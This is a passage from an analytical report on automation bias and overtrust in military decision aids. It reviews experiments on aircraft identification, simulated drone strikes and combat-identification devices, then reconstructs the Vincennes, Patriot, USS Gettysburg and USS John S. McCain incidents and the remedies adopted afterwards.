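However, the curve includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people resisted more bad advice, or that they also ignored more good advice. Another result supports the first explanation. Among participants who had done badly in practice, about half of the AI-prompted changes were improvements for those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70% for those with a lot. The right-hand end of the curve, which would matter most for a trained operator, is based on few people. Three-quarters of participants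 scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs to 0.9, and only 25 of the 9,016 answered both quiz questions fully.

Confidence in one's own ability mattered too. Participants who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. People who were more positive about AI also took its advice more often. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes a similar result from an experiment with real and synthetic faces, in which AI seemed to mislead people more easily if they had a favourable view of it. In the comparison of cadets and civilians, however, attitudes to AI did not predict errors. The evidence for screening operators with an attitude questionnaire is therefore mixed.

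### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes drone experiments in which people followed bad advice far more often. The participants were 135 university students, who sat with a life-sized talking robot or a projection of it, and 423 Americans online.

Before the trials, the robot introduced itself as fallible, and the experimenters showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. In each of 12 trials, the participant saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a tick for "enemy" and four with a wavy line for "civilian ally". One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried. The robot gave its opinion, the participant answered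 again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot could not actually process the images, and it contradicted the participant in half of the trials regardless of whether the participant was right.

When the robot disagreed, students reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and online participants 67.3%, but almost nobody did so when it agreed. Decisions to fire or hold back followed the same pattern, with reversals in 61.9% and 66.7% of cases. Students were right in 72.1% of trials at first, but in only 53.8% after the robot disagreed. Online participants fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. Accuracy can fall below half because random disagreement doesn't depend on whether the person is wrong. If a person is right 65% of the time, an adviser who contradicts them at random will be right in only 35% of those disagreements.

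Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust and point out that participants might have noticed that a robot which disagreed half the time was faulty. That would have been hard to detect. A robot that really was right 90% of the time, paired with a student who was right 72% of the time, would disagree in about four of 12 trials on average, and in six or more trials in about one session in six. Participants had little other evidence, because nobody told them which answers were correct. They also sensibly tended to change their answers when they were less confident. Students who gave way had rated their first answer at 49 on a 100-point confidence scale, compared with 66 for those who held firm.

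Their mistake was to assume from the start that the robot was better at the task than they were. Online participants rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, without having seen any evidence of how well it performed. Those who thought the robot more intelligent deferred to it more often.

The gap between 58% or 67% here and 8% or 18% in the aircraft study is partly due to how the studies counted. Holbrook and colleagues counted only trials in which the robot contradicted the participant, while the aircraft figures include people whose own view matched the AI's wrong advice. The evidence on the screen probably matters more. In the easy aircraft rounds, participants had seen enough of the aircraft to verify the answer against a guide. In the drone task, the symbol had gone and participants could check the advice only against their memory. The drone experiments therefore measure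 how readily people defer when they are unsure, while the easy aircraft rounds come closer to automation bias as the term is normally used, where a check would have exposed the error. Real targeting includes both situations, since an analyst may have a second image of the vehicle or only a blurred one that has already left the screen.

Participants in both groups deferred to the machine's advice less often if they had first identified the people as civilians. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that unreliable software may dissuade people from attacking more easily than it persuades them to attack. That might protect some civilians, but it would also lead operators to wrongly spare real threats. The missiles were simulated, so participants had no reason to fear for their own lives.

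### Older work on rifles and cockpits

These recent surveys tested advice given once per decision. Earlier researchers studied devices that run continuously and real or simulated rule-based automation, none of which was presented as AI.

In the late 2000s Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands studied an aid that helps infantry soldiers tell friend from foe. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises the work for Canada's defence research agency. A device on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes, the target could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder.

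How much a soldier should rely on the lack of a reply depends partly on how many friends have working transponders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patrol meets as many friends as enemies. If three-quarters of the friends have working transponders, 80% of the people who do not answer are enemies. If only half do, the figure drops to 67%, and the soldier should want stronger visual evidence before firing. Wang and his co-authors used this idea to measure reliance on the device. From the share of enemies that participants shot and the share of friends they shot by mistake, they calculated how well each participant could tell enemies from friends and how readily the participant fired. Theory gives a best level of readiness for each level of reliability and for how serious each kind of mistake is. Participants who fired more readily than that when the device got no reply were relying on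 it too much, and those who fired less readily were relying on it too little.

This is a better test than counting changes of answer, because it compares behaviour with a standard based on the device's actual accuracy. The participants were poor at estimating that accuracy on their own. Their trust depended on what they believed about the device, and their firing depended on their trust, but their beliefs were often wrong. Once the experimenters told them the true figure, their trust and reliance became appropriate.

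*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, a 2003 experiment, tested twelve soldiers on a similar decision more than twenty years before Kahn and colleagues did. The soldiers had to choose whether to fire with poor visibility and an unreliable aid. Kahn and colleagues' claim to have the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population is therefore true at most for bias in the strict sense.

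Researchers have also studied what happens when a machine does the monitoring. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple desktop simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

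After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability noticed its failures much less often than those whose routine's reliability changed. When monitoring was their only task, participants caught failures very efficiently whatever the reliability. In this experiment, complacency appeared only when participants had other tasks and the machine's reliability was constant. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found the same pattern in later studies. Participants consistently made more automation-bias errors with aids whose accuracy was constantly high than with aids whose accuracy varied.

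### What the tested remedies achieved

The West Point result can't show whether training works, because cadets differ from civilians in too many other ways, and no experiment described so far assigned some people to training and others to none. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* judged training ineffective. It also found automation bias in teams as well as in individuals, so adding a second officer to the console may not help much if both officers read the same label.

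There is more support for telling operators how good the machine is, although the cadets were responding to a label on the advice. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference. The comparable civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers, changing their answers in 11.7% and 11.4% of cases. *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) similarly found that 41 people searching for targets complied more readily with an aid that was both highly confident and described as an expert.

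Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the "tested" adviser was wrong exactly as often as the untested one, so cadets gained nothing by following it more. They were right to care about testing, but they could not have known that this label did not indicate better accuracy. In the Canadian experiments, participants received an accurate reliability figure, and it helped. A stated reliability improves decisions only if it holds in the operator's conditions, which is hard to guarantee for a brittle machine-learning system.

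How a display presents the reliability figure also affects how well people use the device. A follow-up by Heather Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested a graphic that faded and broke up as the rifle device became less reliable, and the graphic helped participants tell enemies from friends. Participants also relied on the device more appropriately when the display combined the device's reliability with its verdict than when it showed them separately. Both changes are cheap, and neither requires soldiers to remember a percentage from a briefing.

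Explanations are a less certain remedy. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The designs that worked best made users verify the output independently.

The remedy most often recommended is to make people think for themselves. Holbrook and colleagues also recommend it, citing an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such "cognitive forcing" reduced overtrust among people planning healthy meals. Possible versions include a pause before the advice appears, and advice that appears only on request. Yet the drone participants had given an answer and rated their confidence in it before they heard from the robot, and most still gave way when it disagreed. Asking for a first opinion may help, but the drone and aircraft experiments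 cannot show how much, because none included a group that received the advice first. It is clearly not enough when people doubt their own answer and have nothing left to check.

Making the machine seem less human barely reduced how often people deferred to it. Online participants gave way to a talking humanoid in 67.9% of disagreements, to a talking box with cameras in 68.9%, and to the same box with silent text messages in 65.1%. The robot's physical presence in the room made no difference to the students' choices. The small effect of conversation is the closest evidence these experiments offer about advice from a language model. But the robot made scripted comments such as "I don't agree", while a language model can produce a paragraph of plausible reasons tailored to the case.

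The 1993 experiment suggests that varying a machine's reliability could help with the monitoring problem. No armed force would make a good detector worse on purpose, but it could plant known errors during exercises to give operators a reason to keep looking. Parasuraman and colleagues' other result suggests a simpler remedy: giving the person who watches the automation fewer other tasks. That is expensive, since armed forces often buy automation to save staff.

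### From the screen to the battlefield

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that identifying aircraft is a junior task, and that there was no reason to expect ordinary people to do it differently from military operators. The later study with cadets undermines that defence, because cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of about the same age. Rates from the public should therefore not stand in for rates among soldiers, nor, for the same reason, should rates from cadets stand in for those of an experienced Patriot crew.

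Holbrook and colleagues are more cautious. They state that their task doesn't resemble real procedures for detecting threats and wasn't especially stressful, and that researchers should repeat it with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff.

The survey's short length is another weakness. Cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete it, including the questionnaire. In the 1993 simulator experiment, the effect of constant reliability appeared only after about 20 minutes, and only among people with other tasks to do. A short survey with a single task would miss that kind of complacency even if every participant were prone to it.

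The machines in these experiments are also wrong too often to be realistic, because experimenters need enough errors to study. Cadets in Kahn and colleagues' experiment received roughly 258 wrong recommendations, and software with a 2% error rate would have needed about 13,000 rounds to produce that many. But ten rounds of random advice, with no feedback on whether it was right, cannot create the kind of trust an operator has after seeing a system succeed for months. If Lyell and Coiera's pattern holds, wrong recommendations from a good system may get through more often than the 8% measured for cadets.

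Fear and expectation could shift operators' judgments in either direction. In another experiment from the Canadian project, 28 army reservists patrolled a virtual village in a modified video game and decided whom to shoot. They mistook friends and neutrals for enemies slightly more often when a written briefing had warned of a general threat. If a written warning can have that effect, a crew that expects an attack may well read an ambiguous contact as hostile whatever the computer shows. The crew of the USS Vincennes did this in 1988 when it rejected correct data about an airliner.

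Some researchers are moving closer to military work. *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) is about people who control collaborative combat aircraft, drones designed to fly alongside a crewed fighter, in complex missions. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2026), from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, is about reliance under a heavy workload, the condition in which participants in the 1993 study stopped noticing failures.

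Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to carry over to combat than its percentages. There is no obvious reason why a fading symbol that helped students with a simulated rifle would hinder infantry with a real one, although the size of the benefit could change a great deal. A figure such as 8% or 67% depends on the particular mix of task difficulty, advice and people in the experiment. Multiplying it by the number of recommendations in a campaign would give a precise number with very little evidence to support it.

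## Investigations of air-defence crews that fired on friendly or civilian aircraft

Outsiders can use public evidence to reconstruct each step of three cases in which American air-defence crews fired on friendly or civilian aircraft. The cases involved the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988, Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003 and the cruiser USS Gettysburg in 2024. The automation in all three was rule-based.

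### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. An aircraft appeared on the ship's radar, and the crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The decision to fire came about four minutes later. Two missiles destroyed the aircraft, which was an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people on board.

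The Navy's inquiry, known as the Fogarty report, compared data from the ship's Aegis system with what the crew had reported. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, the Aegis data showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, but the crew reported that it was descending as it approached the ship, as an attacking fighter might.

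Ding discusses several explanations for the word "descending". Congress and the Navy pointed to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously misread information that does not fit. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway later reconstructed a different sequence, in which Aegis first labelled the airliner as track 4474, then switched it to 4131, a number that a nearby American ship had entered. The computer then reused 4474 for a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. A sailor who asked for the altitude of 4474 would have received the Navy aircraft's correct, falling altitude instead of the airliner's. Someone may also have read the shrinking distance to the airliner as its altitude.

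In every version, Aegis had the airliner's correct altitude, and the crew acted on a belief that contradicted it. The case therefore counts as a rejection of correct machine output, the opposite of an error of commission. It is much less clear whether it was algorithm aversion, because none of these explanations involves a crew member seeing the correct altitude and deciding that the computer was wrong. If Dotterway is right, the crew believed the screen but had called up the wrong aircraft.

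The display made all of these mistakes easier to make. It showed altitude as a number but didn't show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to work that out during a battle by comparing readings taken at different times, in their heads or on a scratch pad. A simple trend indicator would probably have helped any competent crew, so the shootdown was at least partly a failure of teamwork between the crew and the system.

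### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot's operators are in the loop in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode they are on the loop and can only stop an engagement. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s that was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in the crowded air lower down, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode.

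The Army changed its mind about automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. There were reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and the Army ended the war confident in the mode.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Patriot units had no air-defence role in the Iraq War, but they could fire at such a missile to protect themselves. The battery fired at the Tornado and killed both airmen.

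Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, which Ding quotes, gives about one minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two estimates may measure from different moments. In a minute, the crew might have had time to check the label with another unit, but in ten seconds it could do little except accept or reject it.

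A query might not have helped. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships lacked the links and software to share what they saw and match up their tracks, though planners tended to assume they did this routinely. The IFF system had already failed in many exercises, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it.

Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. According to Hawley, the developers did not fully correct this, and the information never reached the people who trained the operators. Everyone assumed that operators would catch the errors, but no one had tested whether they could.

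Two days after the Tornado was lost, a US Air Force F-16 hit a Patriot battery with a missile. The battery's radar had locked on to the F-16, and the pilot took the battery for an enemy missile site. Nobody was hurt. Ding notes that pilots already feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often. There is little public information about what the pilot's instruments showed, so the event is better evidence of poor identification across the whole force than of how Patriot's operators performed.

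After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before anything fired. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that the system could not shoot until someone returned a launcher to ready. About a week after the F-16 incident, this workaround contributed to the loss of a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley's 2017 account gives the steps:

1. Interference between radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile.
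2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for an engagement, not to begin one.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.
4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the predicted position, found no missile there, and locked on to the F/A-18.

The pilot died. Hawley says the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Either way, this was mode confusion, because the order to make ready, like the toy drone's "hold" button, was dangerous in only one mode.

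According to the Defense Science Board and Hawley's 2007 study, the system classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In the 2017 version, the computer reported an object that did not exist and never mislabelled the aircraft. An investigator who accepted the shorter description would look for a fault in the classification rules and could miss both the interference and the order.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have aborted the missile in flight and the board thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considered this hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

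### Hawley's diagnosis and the Army's changes

In 2004 the general in charge of Army air defence asked Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory to explain how the Army had got into this position. The general did not want another analysis of the incidents themselves, which boards of inquiry had already examined in detail. The team read the boards' documents, interviewed people at Fort Bliss and watched crews train.

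Hawley writes that Patriot's designers paid little attention to whether people could do the tasks that automation left to them, a problem Bainbridge had already described in process plants. The Army then taught crews to rely on Patriot, and Hawley describes its culture as one that emphasised "trusting the system without question". Crews qualified by performing set drills, and inexperienced soldiers often held key positions at both battery and battalion level. The board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to so limited a standard.

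Hawley concludes that the operators showed automation bias. This is plausible, but it rests mainly on what the Army had taught its crews. The published studies contain no record of what the crew that fired on the Tornado looked at beforehand, or of whether it had usable evidence against the system's label. Hawley also had a stake in the answer because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. However, the Defense Science Board finished its own inquiry a few months before Hawley reported and reached a similar view of the operators' trust in the system.

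The Air Force's remedy was the quickest. After the second shootdown, it barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile can arrive before permission does, so the rule largely took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested.

The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, explains that when this control is on, an operator has to consent explicitly to each engagement. It provides the second look that commanders had wanted from standby. Had it been on, the order to make the launchers ready should not have fired anything. The Army also tried a coordination centre at battalion level, because it believed two people in a van could no longer manage an engagement alone. It also taught trainees how to question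 the system's labels.

These changes did not remove the problem. Around 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software meant to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq, but friendly shootdowns were still far too frequent. Hawley thought the crews had been badly prepared, so the test could not show how much the software was to blame. His team then demonstrated training built around hard cases and expert instructors, with good results. Units could later acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

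### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired on two US Navy F/A-18F jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier's strike group. Earlier that night the group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen, who responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected.

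The first missile destroyed a jet, but its two crew members ejected and survived. The second missed its target by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser's crew also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

Gettysburg's screens showed the jets as "unknown", but the crew believed they were anti-ship cruise missiles. The crew decided for themselves that the jets were hostile, whereas in the Tornado case Patriot's computer had made that classification.

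Several sources that should have identified the jets failed on the same night:

- The IFF system had been failing on and off for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists faults that included stale replies on the screen.
- Link 16, the network over which ships and aircraft automatically exchange positions and identities, was down for about three hours that evening and had been unreliable before that.
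- A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had reduced the coverage of the main radar until shortly before the engagement.
- The radar aircraft overhead had a fault of its own.

The watch in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship, changed while the jets were returning. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know about the IFF fault. The crew also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Investigators quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

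That belief changed how the operators interpreted the screen. As with the rifle device in the Canadian experiments, the lack of a friendly reply is weak evidence of an enemy if the equipment may be broken. The operators' mistake also resembles mode confusion, because they thought their ship's IFF was working when it was not.

Gettysburg's crew had little experience working with the strike group it was defending. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. A ten-day group exercise before the deployment had shrunk to two days because the Navy was short of a refuelling ship. The crew took no part in planning that night's strikes, and members of the watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. The captain was surprised to learn that jets from the strike had stayed airborne to hunt drones and missiles.

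Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but TWZ reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. On the carrier, the battle watch captain, who could have overruled the cruiser, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The two launches came within about a minute of each other, so only a very fast order could have prevented the one at the second jet. Such an order would also have protected the third aircraft.

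Investigators judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent it. In the Tornado case, by contrast, the crew that fired may have lacked both.

Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, had given a more technical account months earlier in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. Eyer explains that ships in a strike group under attack are expected to destroy anything they have not positively identified as friendly, which makes "unknown" almost as dangerous a label as "hostile". One operator got a valid IFF reply from the jet. Then part of the radar shut down for the helicopter, and when the jet reappeared, an operator labelled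 it an incoming missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the computer.

Eyer blames the program that combines this information inside Aegis. He says it reached the ship with faults that nobody had disclosed to the crew, and that it held up IFF replies, Link 16 positions and electronic-warfare reports. If he is right, three apparently independent ways of recognising a friend shared a single point of failure. As a last safeguard, the missile system will not fire at a target that returns a valid IFF reply, but this offers no protection when the reply does not get through.

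Eyer relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy released its findings in December 2025. Those findings confirm the helicopter landing and the faults in IFF and Link 16, but give less support to the claim about undisclosed faults. A Navy officer told reporters that the service had found the IFF problem on other ships, but this does not establish whether anyone knew about it before the shootdown.

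The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million to correct deficiencies in Aegis, including the IFF problem. It has also started 15 training initiatives, and the admiral who oversaw the investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of units. The Navy has published no test showing whether a crew in Gettysburg's position would now recognise the jets. Such a test would be useful because the Army found similar failures when it tested Patriot after paying for the software fixes.

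The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members speaking up firmly) and poor cohesion. It leaves out most of the technical details and mentions neither IFF nor Link 16.

### Trust, training or procurement

The Patriot system supplied a wrong label in one shootdown and a false track in the other, and its operators did not stop the engagement. Aegis, by contrast, supplied correct data about the airliner in 1988 and incomplete data about the jets in 2024, and both times the crew decided that the aircraft was an enemy. Overreliance on the computer alone therefore does not explain all of these incidents.

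Ding argues that armed forces make accidents more likely by buying software under the "waterfall" method. The buyer fixes the requirements, contractors design and build to them, and operators try the product near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. As a result, in Ding's account, screens and controls are confusing, developers fail to foresee how crews will use the system, and operators often find hazards too late for a redesign.

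Ding's best evidence on confusing screens concerns the Vincennes. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier versions of such equipment. In the 1970s he argued for an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but he was overruled. Jaffe recalls that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting lasting a few hours. Hawley told Ding a similar story about an early Patriot control panel, which was so sensitive that an insect could change the settings by landing on it, but which the Army fielded because the money had already been spent.

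Ding illustrates unforeseen use with a Patriot failure in 1991, when a Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. A timing error made Patriot's tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they did not rush to release it because they doubted that crews would run the system that long without restarting it.

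The table sets the three explanations against the shootdowns, with the Patriot cases separated because they failed differently.

| Shootdown | Too much trust in the machine | Training and organisation | Late feedback from operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Poor fit: the crew acted against correct data | Partial fit: little experience with Aegis under stress | Good fit: an engineer had asked for the missing indicator |
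| Patriot, Tornado | Good fit, though inferred from how crews trained | Good fit: nobody taught crews about the known errors | Good fit: tests exposed the errors, which remained |
| Patriot, F/A-18 | Poor fit: commanders had just added a second look | Good fit: the director missed what his order would do | Partial fit: the danger came from a workaround in the field |
| Gettysburg | Partial fit: the crew assumed that IFF worked | Good fit: short joint training and a bad change of watch | Partial fit: software faults, but no finding about feedback |

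Too much trust explains only one of the four well. Teaching crews to trust their computers less would also be risky as a general lesson. If the Navy had told every crew to do so, a crew like that of Vincennes might have been even more likely to believe its own account of a diving fighter.

Training and organisation fit every row at least partly, but this is weak evidence, because after any accident investigators can find some exercise that the crew had missed. A better test is whether other crews with the same equipment did better. More than 30 US warships had taken part in the fighting around the Red Sea, and the Navy says the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers. If other crews coped with the same fault, something about Gettysburg mattered, and its weak ties to the strike group are an obvious possible cause. But this was a single event, and it was partly bad luck that a helicopter was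 landing at the wrong moment. The Patriot cases do not allow this comparison, because poor training was general. It raised the risk for every battery, so it does not explain why these particular ones fired.

Ding doubts that better training would have prevented much. He argues that even a very experienced Patriot crew would have had little time or information with which to overrule the computer. This is persuasive for the Tornado, particularly if the crew had only ten seconds, but not for Gettysburg, where investigators found that people had both the information and the time.

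Ding's argument is stronger than most explanations offered after an accident, for two reasons. First, government auditors collected evidence of weak Aegis testing before Vincennes fired, so hindsight cannot have shaped it. They found that crews in sea trials could guess the direction, timing and type of the mock attacks. Second, Ding explains that official inquiries seldom reach the same conclusion because the officers who run them tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The Fogarty report never mentions RCA, though it mentions the captain of Vincennes more than 70 times.

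The argument is weaker as an account of why accidents happen when they do. Armed forces bought most of their older software by the waterfall method, and much of it never contributed to a shootdown. To show that the method raises the risk, Ding would need to compare similar weapons developed in different ways. His contrasting case is a flight-planning tool from Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit that worked closely with users. When the tool had trouble handling the number of flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the developers repaired it within 12 hours. That is good evidence that close contact with users speeds up repairs, but a planning tool does not have to distinguish a fighter from a missile in under a minute. Ding's Patriot chapter also relies heavily on Hawley, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigators would be.

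Ding concedes that the false track behind the F/A-18 shootdown better fits a rival theory, the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accidents". Perrow's theory holds that complicated systems with little slack will sometimes fail through combinations of events that nobody could reasonably foresee. Hawley applies the term to both Patriot shootdowns, but that seems too generous to the Army in the Tornado case, because the Army's own tests had found the problem.

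Gettysburg is a useful check on Ding because its findings were published after he wrote. Eyer's account, in which nobody told the crew about known faults, would fit his procurement argument closely. The Navy's account, in which the wider IFF problem was discovered after the shootdown, would also fit, as a weakness that testing had missed. However, none of the published findings attributes the faults to a lack of operators' advice during development or describes a confusing screen as the main problem. The crew needed to know that IFF was unreliable, and they could have learned this from a status light or a proper briefing at the change of watch.

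The remedies that followed are also specific to their cases. Weapon Safe would not have protected the F/A-18F over the Red Sea, because a person had already decided to fire. Better IFF software would not have saved the Iranian airliner, because Aegis already had its correct altitude. An indicator for climbing and descending would not have shown the Patriot crew that the aircraft labelled as an anti-radiation missile was a Tornado. Before copying another service's fix, a navy or army therefore needs to establish whether its own crews are more likely to receive a false label, misread a correct one, or receive no label.

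## Investigations of ship and drone accidents

The Patriot director who ordered launchers to ready in 2003 had lost track of a mode, but investigators could only infer this from the order. Control systems on ships and drones record which console is in control and what commands it sends, so investigators can sometimes determine to the second when an operator became confused. They did so for the destroyer USS John S. McCain in 2017 and nearly did so for a Predator B drone in 2006. Both had rule-based controls, as did the British Watchkeeper drone.

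### USS John S. McCain, 2017

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned left across the bow of the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The bridge crew believed that the steering had failed, but it was working, and control had shifted to the adjacent console.

A year earlier, technicians had replaced the ship's traditional controls with touch screens. The new console had two stations side by side, the helm and the lee helm. One sailor at the helm normally controlled both steering and speed, but a sailor at the lee helm could take over either task. In computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to confirm a transfer of steering, while in backup manual mode a sailor at any station could take over the steering without confirmation from another. Miller, Rose and colleagues explain in a ProPublica investigation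 that the backup mode allowed sailors elsewhere in the ship to steer at once if an attack destroyed the bridge.

The captain, Alfredo Sanchez, ordered the steering into backup manual mode at about 4:36 that morning. The system had raised 63 alerts that month, mostly about the steering, and Sanchez no longer trusted its automated functions in crowded waters. Two other captains had told him they felt the same. The written guidance made computer-assisted steering the normal mode, but crews on similar ships also commonly used backup manual, according to Soule's summary of the official reports, *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*. Sanchez had good reason to distrust the system, but backup manual lacked the one safeguard against an accidental transfer of steering control.

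At 5:19, the commanding officer of the USS *John S McCain* saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the ship's speed at the same time, and ordered the lee helm to take over speed control. Sailors had to transfer control of the two propeller shafts one at a time, using a drop-down menu. The times in the table come from the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*.

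| Time | State of the ship | What the bridge crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | Lee helm takes the steering and the rudder centres | The helm still has the steering |
| 5:20:47 | Lee helm takes the left shaft | The transfer of speed control is going normally |
| 5:21:00 | Steering works, from the lee helm | Steering has failed |
| 5:22:07 | Left shaft slows, right shaft does not | Both shafts are slowing |
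| 5:23:01 | A station at the stern takes the steering | The stern station is recovering from a failure |
| 5:23:16 | The helm takes it back | The stern station still has it |
| 5:23:27 | The stern station takes it again | The stern station has it |
| 5:23:58 | Collision | |

The helmsman had been holding one to four degrees of right rudder to stay on course. When steering moved to the lee helm, the rudder centred, the ship began to drift left, and his wheel had no effect. A real steering failure would have felt much the same to him. Both screens showed which station was in control, but Miller and colleagues describe the indicator as a small box of green text only slightly larger than ordinary type in a word processor. A month of steering alarms also made it easy to believe that the rudder was broken.

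The transfer had also changed the mode from backup manual to computer-assisted. The first step in the ship's procedure for a loss of steering was to press a red override button, which gives control to the station where it is pressed. Soule reports that the officer in charge of the watch skipped this step because she believed the system was in backup manual, as it had been until 5:20:39. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates civil transport accidents, found that pressing the button as soon as steering seemed lost would probably have avoided the collision. PassageMaker, a boating magazine, reproduces the NTSB's findings in full.

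Many of the crew also wrongly thought the button sent steering control to the stern. Miller and colleagues write that a sailor on the bridge eventually pressed it for that reason, which took control away from the stern station that had just gained it. But Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision* states that nobody on the bridge pressed it. The Navy's timeline shows the helm regaining control at 5:23:16, which is consistent with someone on the bridge pressing the button but doesn't prove it.

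A second confusion, over the engines, did at least as much to turn the ship. The two throttles on the touch screen had been linked, so moving one moved both, but the transfer unlinked them. The lee helmsman recalled ticking the box to link them again, but investigators found that they had stayed separate. So when Sanchez ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft, and the faster right shaft pushed the bow further left.

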